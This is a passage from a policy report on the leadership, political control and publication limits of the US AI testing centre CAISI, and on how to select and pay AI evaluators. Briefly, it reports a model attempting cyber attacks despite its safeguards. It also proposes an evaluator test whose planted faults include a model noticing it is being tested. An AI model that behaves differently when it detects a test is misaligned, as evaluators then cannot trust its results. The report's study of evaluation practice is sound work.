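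Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, gave a different account in an August letter published by the Democratic members of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna wrote that public reporting indicated the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall. The letter's sources for this are weak evidence about Fall. One is a June newspaper article that predates Fall's resignation, and another, Transformer's article, describes Fall as still leading the centre. Fall may have been pushed out, but the public evidence does not establish it.

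Raman, the director of NIST, then also became acting head of CAISI. He had run NIST for only three weeks. According to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026), the Senate confirmed him on 18 May and he took office on 30 June. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent CAISI director within weeks, but had not done so by 8 November, when the Associated Press reported on the vacancy.

### The White House moves closer

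On 12 October the technology news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three unnamed senior CAISI officials to the White House (summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI six months earlier. That would have been around April, when the department replaced Burns with Fall.

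In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Information's report probably describes the same arrangement, though it relies on different anonymous sources. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the president's decisions on AI.

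If the reports are right, CAISI's senior staff now answer both to Raman, who is formally in charge, and to White House officials, who can ask for results, set priorities and object to a report. Outsiders cannot tell who would be responsible if a finding were dropped.

### What the centre can publish

Political control over a testing centre's director matters more if the director also controls the centre's findings. In June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing results from tests of frontier models. He asked them to allow publication where possible, because outside researchers and companies use the results. Khanna, a Democrat, also complained about missing results in a letter two months later.

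CAISI continued to publish some work. NIST lists its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the Wall Street Journal report. In July CAISI and AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. In their tests, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber attacks. In November NIST used *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) to invite comments on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people perform tasks. "SI", short for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI.

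These publications cover foreign models and general methods, so they do not show that CAISI is free to publish an unwelcome finding about an American company. Even its work on Chinese models may have narrowed. Khanna cited reports that CAISI no longer published findings on whether those models repeat government propaganda, although the president's AI plan had asked for such research.

Officials can have good reasons to withhold results, since a detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help criminals repeat the attack. In June the president ordered the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, while CAISI's official role is to lead unclassified evaluations. Some results may have moved into that classified process. But because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether officials withheld a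 result for security or to spare a company embarrassment. The evidence of interference concerns the publication of results, and none of the reports describes anyone changing a test result.

### Career managers and political appointees

Research on American agencies offers some support for choosing managers from the career service. In *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), the political scientist David Lewis studied about 600 federal programmes, comparing those in bureaus led by political appointees with those in bureaus led by career officials and allowing for differences in the programmes and their agencies. He used scores from the Bush administration's Program Assessment Rating Tool, with which the White House budget office rated each programme from 0 to 100 on its purpose, planning, management and results, with half the weight on results.

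Programmes under appointees scored about five or six points lower than those under career managers. Career managers had usually worked in the bureau longer and led it longer, and both were associated with higher scores. Appointees had more education and more management experience outside government, but neither was associated with better performance.

The budget office worked for the president who had chosen these appointees, so it had little partisan reason to mark them down. But its examiners were mostly career officials and may have favoured managers who knew how to meet their requirements. Presidents may also put appointees in charge of programmes that are already failing or politically contested. Lewis's controls reduce this problem, but managers were not assigned at random, so the appointees may not have caused the whole gap.

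For CAISI, the finding on experience is more useful than the average gap. A director needs time to learn which results are reliable and which evaluators to trust on a given subject. Fall had only three months to do this, while Christiano had been at the centre for about two years when the department was looking for a director in April 2026. But a good evaluator may lack the management skills or the desire to run the centre.

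### Officials whose politics differ from the president's

Leaders who want allies in government can point to a study by Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*. They matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration records and studied the officers who oversee government contracts. When the presidency changes party, a Democratic officer and a Republican officer swap positions, so that one now shares the president's party and the other no longer does. In outline, the comparison is:

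*cost overrun = β × (1 if the officer and president belong to different parties, 0 if the same) + officer effect + year effect + error*

β measures how the same person's results change when a different party holds the White House.

Cost overruns were about 8 per cent higher when the officer and the president belonged to different parties. If an officer's contracts ran $10 million over budget under a president of the same party, they would be expected to run about $10.8 million over under one from the other party. Spenkuch and colleagues found signs that lower morale was responsible, with officers less motivated to pursue the goals of an administration they disagreed with.

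An evaluator might also put less effort into work for leaders they distrust. Weak evaluation work is hard to detect, so lost effort could do more damage than in contracting, where overruns eventually appear in the accounts. But the study does not show that replacing the mismatched officers would save money. New officers would have less experience, and they would be the mismatched ones after the next change of party. Post offices in the nineteenth century made fewer errors once politicians stopped replacing their staff after elections.

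The study also covers career officers rather than agency heads, and it measures party membership. According to the press, the problem with Burns was a former employer. That objection could apply even to a director who shared all of the president's political goals.

### Competitive selection of hospital directors in Chile

Chile tried combining competition with political choice. From the mid-2000s, it gradually extended a selection system for senior public managers to the directors of public hospitals. The government advertises the post, recruitment specialists assess the applicants, and a committee draws up a shortlist. The official responsible for the hospital then chooses from the shortlist and need not pick the top scorer.

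*Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Otero and Muñoz, 2022) compared changes in death rates at hospitals that had adopted the system with changes at those that had not yet done so. Patient deaths fell by about 8 per cent, which would mean two or three fewer deaths per 1,000 patients in a hospital where 30 per 1,000 had been dying. Changes in the kinds of patients admitted did not explain the fall.

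Chile's new system mainly replaced doctors who had no management training with directors who had studied management. The improvement came from hospitals that recruited better managers. Chile also raised directors' pay as part of the reform, so the 8 per cent improvement is the combined effect of higher pay and competitive selection. A competition for CAISI's director at the current salary might attract weaker candidates than Chile's did.

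Chile could also judge its directors by the number of deaths, but CAISI has no comparable measure. The committee shortlisting candidates for CAISI would therefore need members who can judge evaluation work, and many people with that expertise have ties to AI companies.

The three studies measure different things, so their effects cannot be ranked by size:

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
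| Lewis | Appointees with career managers | Appointees' programmes scored 5 or 6 points lower out of 100 |
| Spenkuch and colleagues | The same contract officer under presidents of each party | Overruns 8% higher when the parties differed |
| Otero and Muñoz | Hospitals before and after competitive selection and higher pay | Deaths 8% lower |

A government could both lose something when staff disagree with its aims and lose more when it fills management posts with people who do not know the work. Chile's shortlist addresses the second problem but still lets politicians reject someone they could not work with.

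### Why a politician might choose the director

An elected government is responsible for how it deals with dangerous AI. If the director of CAISI tests the wrong models or spends its small budget badly, voters cannot remove the director, but they can punish the politicians who made the appointment. This argument for political appointment is strongest for setting priorities, such as whether to examine biological or cyber risks first, and much weaker for deciding whether a model passed a test.

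A director also needs access to the people who make decisions. Transformer describes CAISI as marginal when the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and officials briefed Fall on its abilities, but people closer to the president made the decision. Even an excellent evaluation is of little use to a government if nobody with authority reads it. Some people told the Associated Press that moving CAISI closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

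Ministers and presidents may also have more trust in a director they chose. They may share sensitive plans with that person more readily and be more willing to believe bad news. A director the White House regards as an ally of Anthropic could find it hard to persuade the president that an Anthropic model was safe.

Fall's experience weakens these arguments. He had served in Trump's first administration and the department chose him over Burns, but he had little influence over the export decision and left after three months. In Britain, by contrast, Jade Leung is both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. Both technical staff and politically chosen directors can have access to a leader, but only if the leader wants their advice.

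### Why a testing body might need more distance

CAISI's results are useful only if people believe them. A company that fails a test will look for signs of political bias, and the public may distrust a pass if the president is friendly with the company's owner. A politically chosen director creates this suspicion even when the testing is honest. The suspicion is worse when the government is in a dispute with a company it tests, as it was with Anthropic in April 2026.

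Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Critics of the reporting arrangement fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. An administration could also publish damaging results about a company that had offended it and withhold such results about the company's rivals.

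Statistical agencies have faced similar pressure. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, on the day of a weak jobs report, and accused the agency of rigging its figures. The commissioner's four-year term did not prevent the dismissal. The bureau's staff still had one advantage over CAISI's evaluators. Federal rules require statistical agencies to announce the dates of major economic releases in advance, so people notice if a figure fails to appear.

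CAISI cannot plan its reports so far ahead, because it depends on companies' release dates. It could commit to publishing a short summary within a set number of days of each major model's release, with someone other than the director deciding which details are too dangerous to include. A director would then have to explain a missing summary. In May 2026, according to Quartz, CAISI removed from its website the details of testing agreements it had announced that month with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The public could see the removal without inside information, but no explanation followed.

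### What went wrong with Burns and Fall

The clearest failure in April was in the appointment process. Burns's public LinkedIn profile listed his work at Anthropic. If that work disqualified him, the White House and the Commerce Department should have settled that before he started. If the Post's account is right, the department chose him before the White House had checked where he had worked. The invitation to Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre at about that time may have added to the confusion over who had to agree to an appointment.

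A Chilean-style competition would have made such a mistake less likely, because the committee would have examined each candidate's background before producing a shortlist. It would not have guaranteed Burns the job, since the commerce secretary could still have refused to pick anyone from Anthropic. But the secretary would have had to choose from candidates whom experts had already judged capable.

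Conflict-of-interest rules do not explain the episode well. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect companies in which they have a financial interest, unless they sell it or obtain a waiver. Ethics rules also normally bar new officials from specific matters involving a former employer for a year. A deputy could have overseen the tests of Anthropic's models while Burns ran the rest of the centre. This would have been awkward at a small centre that tests models from only a handful of leading companies, but officials could have decided it was unworkable before offering Burns the job. The reports do not show whether they considered this.

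These rules work less well for officials who leave. Some former senior officials cannot lobby their old agency for a year, but they can generally take a job with a company it tested, as Kelly eventually did. A stricter rule on later jobs would give evaluators less reason to worry about angering a possible employer, but it would also deter applicants, who already accept lower pay.

Better selection can give a centre a capable director, but it does not protect that director from dismissal. New federal employees have few protections, so even a career official who had won the director's job in open competition could have lost it in the first week. Chile's selection system also left managers exposed, and governments that took office in 2010 and 2014 removed many managers it had chosen.

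Congress could give the director a fixed term and require a stated reason for dismissal, though Supreme Court decisions since 2020 have narrowed its power to stop the president from dismissing the heads of executive bodies. Transformer reports that the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would put CAISI's existence and functions into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Putting the centre into law would make it harder for a later administration to abolish, but would not by itself keep a director in office or guarantee publication.

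Fall's resignation is harder to classify. If the job really was temporary, the mistake was to replace Burns with someone who would soon leave and to have no successor ready. If the White House forced Fall out, the resignation is another example of weak protection from removal. Fall may also have wanted to leave. Whatever the reason, CAISI lost a director within three months, and the person who took over was already running all of NIST.

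## Can a ranked test pick out good AI evaluators?

Psychologists have measured how well many kinds of hiring test predict performance, mostly in ordinary jobs and never for AI evaluators. Their evidence favours tests that resemble the job. It also implies that small differences in score near the cut-off are a poor guide to who would do the job better.

### How researchers estimate validity

In an ideal study of predictive validity, an employer would test all its applicants, ignore the scores when hiring, and compare the scores of those it hired with their job performance a year or two later. Few employers will pay for a test and then ignore the results. About 80 per cent of studies in this field instead test people who already have the job, according to Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*.

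The raw correlation from such a study is usually too low, partly because supervisors' ratings are an unreliable measure of performance. Researchers correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of 0.60, a typical value, an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.32.

The other cause is range restriction, which arises because nobody sees how rejected applicants would have worked. Suppose a test has a validity of 0.40 among 100 applicants and the employer hires the ten highest scorers. Those ten differ little in score, so effort, luck and other abilities explain most of the differences in their work. The correlation among them would be only about 0.18. Range restriction probably also lowered the correlation between Brazilian judges' examination grades and their output. The standard correction is:

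*corrected correlation = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))*

Here *r* is the correlation among the people hired, and *U* is the standard deviation of all applicants' scores divided by that of the people hired. In the example, *U* is about 2.4, and the formula converts 0.18 back to roughly 0.40. But researchers seldom know *U*.

### The 2022 revision

For two decades, employers and researchers relied on a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which rated tests of general mental ability among the best predictors of job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that such summaries had corrected too much for range restriction.

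Earlier researchers took *U* from the few studies that reported it and applied it to all the others. Those few studies tested applicants, and some of the employers then hired on the scores. If an employer hires the top half of applicants by test score, the standard deviation of scores falls from 1 to 0.60, and the correction raises the validity by up to two-thirds. But existing staff were usually hired some other way. If the employer picked the top half by an interview that correlates 0.5 with the test, the standard deviation falls only to about 0.92, and the correction should be less than 10 per cent.

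Sackett and colleagues therefore made corrections only where they had a sound basis for them. The table gives the old and new averages. The last column shows the level that validity should exceed in nine out of ten cases, since it varies between workplaces.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised average | Exceeded in nine cases out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
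| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work-sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

A later analysis of 113 studies from this century put general ability lower still, at 0.23.

Three of the four best methods in the table are usually specific to a job. Work samples and knowledge tests suit only applicants who already have some of the skills, as most applicants for evaluator jobs do. The wide variation in validity matters as much as the averages, because an institute that writes its own test cannot assume it will get the average result. The validity of structured interviews ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 in the middle 80 per cent of cases, and careless design is one likely reason for the low values.

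Employers can also combine selection methods. Sackett and colleagues calculate that combining six common methods gives a validity of 0.61, and that leaving out the general ability test lowers this only to 0.56. Leaving it out would also narrow the gap between Black and white Americans, whose average scores differ by 0.79 of a standard deviation on general ability tests, 0.67 on work samples and 0.23 in structured interviews. A practical test for evaluators could therefore produce some of the inequality that led to the lawsuit over PACE.

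### The dispute over the corrections

Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the revised ranking misleading. The ranking compares some figures that Sackett and colleagues corrected for range restriction with others they left uncorrected, so a difference between two methods may come from the corrections. Bobko and colleagues also object to ranking interviews against general ability, because an interview is a way of asking questions and can itself measure ability.

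Other critics point out that employers often re-check a test they already use. The existing staff in such a study got their jobs partly through that test, so their scores may cover a much narrower range than applicants' scores. Sackett and colleagues accept that this can happen but think it is rare, because it requires both a very strong correlation between the old hiring method and the new test and an employer who took a tenth of applicants or fewer. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) add in their latest reply, *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, that most of Bobko and colleagues' complaints are unrelated to the decision to leave some figures uncorrected.

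New data partly support Sackett's side. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* (2025) compared existing staff with applicants at two large financial institutions, using the same test and performance measure for both groups. The correlations between test scores and performance did not differ significantly between the groups, and correcting the existing-staff correlations would probably have made them too high. But the study covered only two employers, which is too few to settle a disagreement about hundreds of older studies.

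The dispute matters most for general ability tests, whose validity could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.5. An AI safety institute has little use for such tests, so the dispute matters less to it. A good work sample or structured interview is worth using on either side's figures.

### Ten posts and a hundred candidates

Suppose 100 people compete for ten posts, their scores follow a normal distribution, and the institute hires the ten highest scorers. Those ten will average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on the test. Their expected performance in the job is:

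*expected performance = validity × average score of the people hired*

The ten recruits should perform about 0.35 standard deviations above the average applicant if the test's validity is 0.2, and 0.70 above if it is 0.4.

Even with the better test, the institute would make many hiring mistakes. If it chose its ten recruits at random, about five would turn out worse than the average applicant. The test with a validity of 0.2 would reduce that number to between three and four, and the test with a validity of 0.4 to slightly more than two.

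The ranking is least informative around the cut-off, where candidates' scores are close together. If the average mark is 60 and the standard deviation is 10, the top candidate should get about 85, the tenth 73.1 and the eleventh 72.5. Suppose one marker's score typically differs by 4 marks from what a large panel would give. Averaging two markers' scores reduces this error to 2.8 marks, still about five times the gap between the tenth and eleventh candidates. There is only about a 55 per cent chance that a large panel would also rank the tenth candidate above the eleventh.

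The tenth candidate gets a job and the eleventh does not, although their expected performance differs by about 0.02 standard deviations. The 12-mark gap between the first and the tenth is much too large to be a marking error. An institute could reasonably treat candidates within 3 or 4 marks of each other as tied and choose between them using more evidence, such as a structured interview.

### A practical test for evaluators

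AISI tells applicants they may have to take a coding test. A better work sample for this job would ask candidates to examine a faulty evaluation, because a careless evaluator can report that a dangerous model is safe without anyone noticing the mistake.

In such a test, each candidate would get a short report, the code behind it and the logs of every run. The report might conclude that a model cannot break into a small company network because it failed in all 20 attempts. The examiners would have planted several faults. In six runs, for instance, the model's software tools crashed before it could act, but the scoring program counted these runs as failures. An older model used for comparison had twice the computing budget. In some logs, the new model's output included a remark that the network looked like a test. The examiners would also include a few harmless oddities.

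| Task | Minutes | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Find the faults and explain how each one could distort the result | 50 | 40 |
| Repair the scoring program | 40 | 30 |
| Write 300 words on what the result supports | 30 | 30 |

A strong candidate would exclude the six crashed runs, leaving 14 real failures. After 14 failures and no successes, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Even 20 real failures would lower that limit only to 14 per cent. The candidate should therefore write that the model failed under these conditions and that the test was too small to rule out a serious risk.

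The setters need to write a scoring guide in advance that lists what earns each mark. A candidate who mentions the crashes would get half the marks for that fault, and full marks for also explaining that the crashes make the model look weaker. Candidates would lose marks for calling harmless features serious, because otherwise they would do best by listing everything. The setters should also reserve some marks for real faults they missed.

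Two experts would mark each script separately, without seeing the candidate's name or the other expert's marks. A third would read any script on which they differed by more than 10 marks. Several current evaluators should take the test before candidates do. If the institute's best evaluators do badly, the test probably needs changing.

The institute could adapt its own old evaluations or published ones, and faulty ones are easy to find. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI announced four new reviews of AI benchmarks. It verified one benchmark, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to judge four others (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Exam setters would have to change the details so that candidates could not look up the answers.

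This test would measure only some of the skills the job requires. It would show how well people work for two hours when they are trying their hardest, which may differ from how carefully they check logs in the eighth month of a project. It would also reveal little about whether they can build a realistic network or work with colleagues. Biologists would need a different version from security specialists, and the institute should rank each group separately because a score of 70 on one version may not represent the same level of ability as 70 on the other.

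### Markers, numbers and reluctant candidates

Qualified markers are scarce. If two markers each spend 45 minutes on every script, 100 candidates will take 150 hours of marking, or about four weeks of one evaluator's time. That is still less than the 200 hours needed for two interviewers to spend an hour with each candidate. The institute could use a short, automatically marked test to cut the field to 30, which would reduce the marking to 45 hours. American agencies that piloted screening by specialists also had to take those specialists away from their normal work.

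Finding out whether the test works is harder. With ten recruits, the institute couldn't distinguish the expected correlation of 0.18 from chance. It would need about 240 recruits to have a good chance of detecting the correlation, even with a perfect measure of performance. Hiring that many at ten a year would take 24 years.

A quicker method is to test people who already work there. If their scores and performance correlate at 0.3, about 85 people would be enough to detect the link. AISI has that many technical staff, but the American centre probably does not. Institutes in several countries could share a test and pool the results. Whoever measures performance should not know the scores, because a manager who has seen a high mark may rate that person more generously. Repeat tests by a second team would again be the best measure of performance.

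Parts of the test would date quickly. A question about this year's software for running AI agents may be useless next year, while the ability to notice that a crash has been counted as a failure should remain useful. Examiners can give most of the marks to lasting skills and replace the technical material each time. But candidates who sit different versions can be ranked fairly against one another only if the versions share some questions, and shared questions tend to leak.

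Coaching is a related risk, although its effects are not always bad. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2023) studied a Brazilian school test that universities gradually adopted for admissions. Once places depended on it, the correlation between students' scores and whether they stayed at university and graduated rose by roughly 10 to 30 per cent. Preparing for the test seems to have taught useful skills or shown who would work hard. The score gap between private and state school pupils also grew by about 10 per cent. Practising on faulty evaluations would probably make people better evaluators too, but applicants with friends at an institute would know best what to practise.

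Good candidates may refuse a long test, especially if they have other offers. Suppose a long test has a validity of 0.40 but half of the 100 applicants drop out, regardless of ability. The ten recruits would have an expected performance of 0.56, compared with 0.58 for a shorter test with a validity of 0.33 that everyone takes. The long test would do even worse if the most able applicants were the most likely to drop out. Two hours is therefore a sensible limit for a first test, and paying candidates for their time might keep more of them.

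### When candidates can use AI

The most serious objection is that an AI model could do the test. Anthropic had this problem when hiring performance engineers, who make its models run faster on specialised chips. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, 2026) describes how the company's own models repeatedly beat the test.

Hume's original test gave candidates four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip, and they could use AI. About 1,000 people completed it from early 2024 onwards. By May 2025, more than half of them would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every human result. Hume rewrote the test to begin where Opus 4 had started to struggle and cut the time to two hours, partly because candidates had taken weeks to find a free four-hour slot. Some months later, Claude Opus 4.5 passed the new version in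 under an hour. After two hours, it equalled the best human score, set by someone who had used an earlier Claude model heavily.

Hume rejected a ban on AI because it would be hard to enforce and because engineers use AI in the job. Requiring candidates to beat Claude's score was no better, because people spend about half their time understanding the problem and their best strategy might be to watch the model work. Hume tried a second realistic problem, which Opus 4.5 also solved, and finally chose a set of strange programming puzzles that the model could not solve. The puzzles no longer resemble the job much, and Hume wrote that realistic tests may no longer be an option.

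The evidence that these tests pick good engineers is encouraging but thin. Hume reports that the top scorer in the first group was an immediate success, and that several of the best engineers had come straight from university. Scores on the puzzles match the quality of candidates' past work. But Hume designed the tests, and Anthropic did not hire low scorers for comparison. Stronger models have also appeared since Hume tried the puzzles on Opus 4.5.

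AI might take longer to do well on a test for evaluators, because the test depends on judgement about messy evidence. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as planning research and drafting short articles, and marked their answers as it would its staff's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models averaged 65 per cent. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, all fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. But a candidate who copied such a model's answer might outscore many honest candidates.

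AI help also makes the ranking less reliable. In the earlier example, scores had a standard deviation of 10 marks and the marking error was 2.8. If everyone relies on the same model and the standard deviation shrinks to 4, marking error accounts for about half of the variation in scores.

Employers differ on whether candidates may use AI. Anthropic, in *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*, prohibits it in take-home tests and live interviews unless it tells candidates otherwise. Seldo (2026), in *A proposal*, reports that the design software company Canva replaced its interview on computer science fundamentals with one in which candidates must use AI.

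An AI safety institute could test candidates both with and without AI. Candidates might find the faults in a piece of code in a supervised room without AI, then repair the code with a model that the institute provides. Giving everyone the same model would stop people from gaining an advantage by paying for a better one. The institute should also run the model alone on each task several times and replace any task on which it gets nearly full marks, because that task can no longer distinguish between candidates. Examiners could then talk briefly with candidates to check that they understand what they submitted. Because these conversations would not be anonymous, examiners should use them only to detect cheating, not to adjust marks.

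### Are publications a better guide?

An institute could avoid these difficulties by judging researchers on their papers. But Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, points out that AI makes it easier to prove theorems and write papers, and harder to tell what an author contributed. Authors can disclose their use of AI, but they will word the disclosure carefully once a job depends on it. Many recommendation letters now also seem to be written by AI.

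Fortnow quotes a group of theoretical computer scientists who advise hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of older ones, and to test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. The limit removes the reward for producing many weak papers. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, describes some European hiring committees that already ask applicants to attach three papers and judge those instead of counting publications.

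Counting recent papers has therefore become a poorer guide to an evaluator's ability, though nobody in this debate has measured by how much. A paper is still good evidence if its author can explain and defend it in detail, but many capable evaluators, such as security engineers, have never published one.

AI-written applications cause a similar problem for newcomers. *AI时代的劳动力市场，还能正常运转吗？* (冷眸, 2026) summarises a model by four researchers at Stanford and Cornell of a labour market in which AI makes application documents less informative. Employers in the model respond by relying more on experience, which most hurts people who would suit the job but have never done it. A cheap test before the full assessment can give some of them another chance. The result is theoretical, but it fits a field as new as AI evaluation. AISI's recruiters would probably learn more from a short practical test than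 from the CVs and personal statements they now use for screening.

### Ranking or a pass mark

An institute with test scores could hire strictly in order of score, or set a pass mark and let its experts choose among the people who pass. The better method depends on how much the experts' judgment can improve on selection by score alone.

Suppose again that 100 people take a test with a validity of 0.40. The 30 highest scorers pass, and the institute picks ten of them. The table shows the expected performance of those ten under several procedures, in standard deviations above the average applicant. The estimates use Sackett and colleagues' average validities for interviews, on the assumption that the interview measures something entirely different from the test.

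| How the institute chooses | Expected performance |
|---|---|
| Hire the ten highest scorers | 0.70 |
| Pass mark, then choose at random | 0.46 |
| Pass mark, then unstructured interviews | 0.67 |
| Pass mark, then structured interviews | 0.92 |
| Pass mark, then a formula combining test and structured interview | 0.97 |

Expert choice beats strict ranking only if the experts' judgement has a validity above about 0.22. An ordinary conversational interview falls just short of that on average, while a structured interview easily exceeds it. Interviews and tests partly measure the same things, so the actual gains from interviewing would be smaller than these figures imply.

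The last row does best because the institute uses the differences among the 30 people who passed and does the final weighing with a formula. In a 2013 review of earlier studies, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues compared predictions from formulas with predictions that people made by considering the same information as a whole. The human predictions were consistently and substantially less accurate, even when experts who knew the job and the organisation made them. Experts are still essential for marking the scripts and scoring the interviews, but the review suggests that a formula should combine the scores.

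Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied what happens when managers can overrule a hiring test. Fifteen companies introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they liked. After the companies introduced it, new recruits stayed about 25 per cent longer, which mattered because half of recruits in these jobs left within about three months.

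Some managers hired a yellow or red applicant over a green one much more often than others did. A manager whose rate of exceptions was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6 per cent less time, and these recruits showed no sign of being more productive to make up for it. If the managers who made more exceptions had known something that the test missed, their recruits should have stayed longer. Hoffman and colleagues also found that higher-rated applicants whom a manager had passed over for a red one and then hired in a later month stayed 12 to 14 per cent longer than the red applicants.

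The data do not record job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as posts, where this error is less likely. The kind of work studied is a bigger limitation, because Hoffman and colleagues warn that managers' private knowledge may be more useful in skilled, complex jobs. They cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals added information that the applicants' records lacked. Senior evaluators choosing a future colleague resemble those reviewers more than they resemble a call centre's personnel department.

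A pass mark also gives less protection against favouritism than a ranking does. If 30 people pass, a director can hire a friend who came thirtieth, and nobody can show that this broke a rule. The EU AI Office's procedure has the same weakness. AISI needs an order of merit in open competitions, and it could use a combined score to produce one.

Experts will sometimes know something important that the scores don't reflect, such as that a candidate invented data in a previous job. An institute could let these experts depart from the ranking if they write down their reason before it makes an offer and someone outside the team approves it. It should then record how the people hired this way perform, as it would for everyone else.

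## What industry pay does to a ranked list

Even if a ranked examination puts the best candidates at the top of the list, they may turn down the job. AI companies advertise similar work at starting salaries above the top of the ordinary government scales.

### Salaries and shares

Two adverts describe work very close to an evaluator's. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* would turn real failures of AI agents into repeatable tests. Applicants need no earlier experience of safety work, so OpenAI is recruiting from the same pool of strong engineers that an institute would hope to reach with an open examination. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* would build evaluations and defences against hostile AI agents. The table gives annual salaries for these two jobs and three similar ones at OpenAI, all in San Francisco.

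| Job | Salary |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent safety and evaluations | $380,000–$500,000 |
| OpenAI, frontier cybersecurity risks | $380,000–$500,000 |
| OpenAI, frontier risk mitigations | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI, alignment oversight | $250,000–$445,000 |
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team | $320,000–$850,000 |

OpenAI offers shares on top of these salaries. It advertised a more senior post, the head of its programme for testing dangerous capabilities, at $555,000 plus shares (Shibu, 2025, *OpenAI Is Prepared to Pay Someone $555,000*).

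The top of AISI's ordinary pay scale and the American federal pay ceiling are both about $195,000. An evaluations researcher at OpenAI starts on nearly twice that. AISI offered its chief research officer £230,000 to £240,000, roughly the bottom of Anthropic's range for an engineer. Some of the gap reflects the cost of living in San Francisco, where Anthropic requires recruits for the engineering job to move.

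Share awards widen the gap further. Anthropic's staff cost it $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107,000 per employee per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That total includes salaries, bonuses, benefits, payroll taxes and shares (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*). Shares accounted for $1.07 billion of it (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses*). At this rate, with 5,300 employees, Anthropic would spend about $810,000 a year per employee on shares and $480,000 on everything else. These averages cover all staff, including lawyers and salespeople.

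The press reported a much larger figure when Anthropic went public in November 2026. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) put employees' combined holdings at $232 billion. The average is a poor guide to what a new recruit would get, because it is pulled up by at least 400 early employees who hold $100 million or more each. The total is also a gross value. *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) counts 1.77 billion options at the full share price of $83, but employees normally have to pay to turn options into shares.

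Such wealth could help an institute in some cases. Someone who has already made several million dollars can afford to take a government salary, and may care more about the work. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and who left after a year. But most candidates on a ranked list will not be rich, and for them an industry offer is a chance to become rich.

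### When the best candidates refuse

In this example, 100 candidates again compete for ten posts, and the test has a validity of 0.40. The institute makes offers in order of score and goes down the list whenever someone refuses. The last column gives the validity of a test that would do equally well if nobody refused.

| Who accepts | Average test score | Expected performance | Equivalent validity |
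|---|---|---|---|
| All of the top ten | 1.75 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Ten of the top twenty, spread evenly | 1.40 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Ten of the top thirty, spread evenly | 1.16 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| None of the top ten, all of the next ten | 1.05 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

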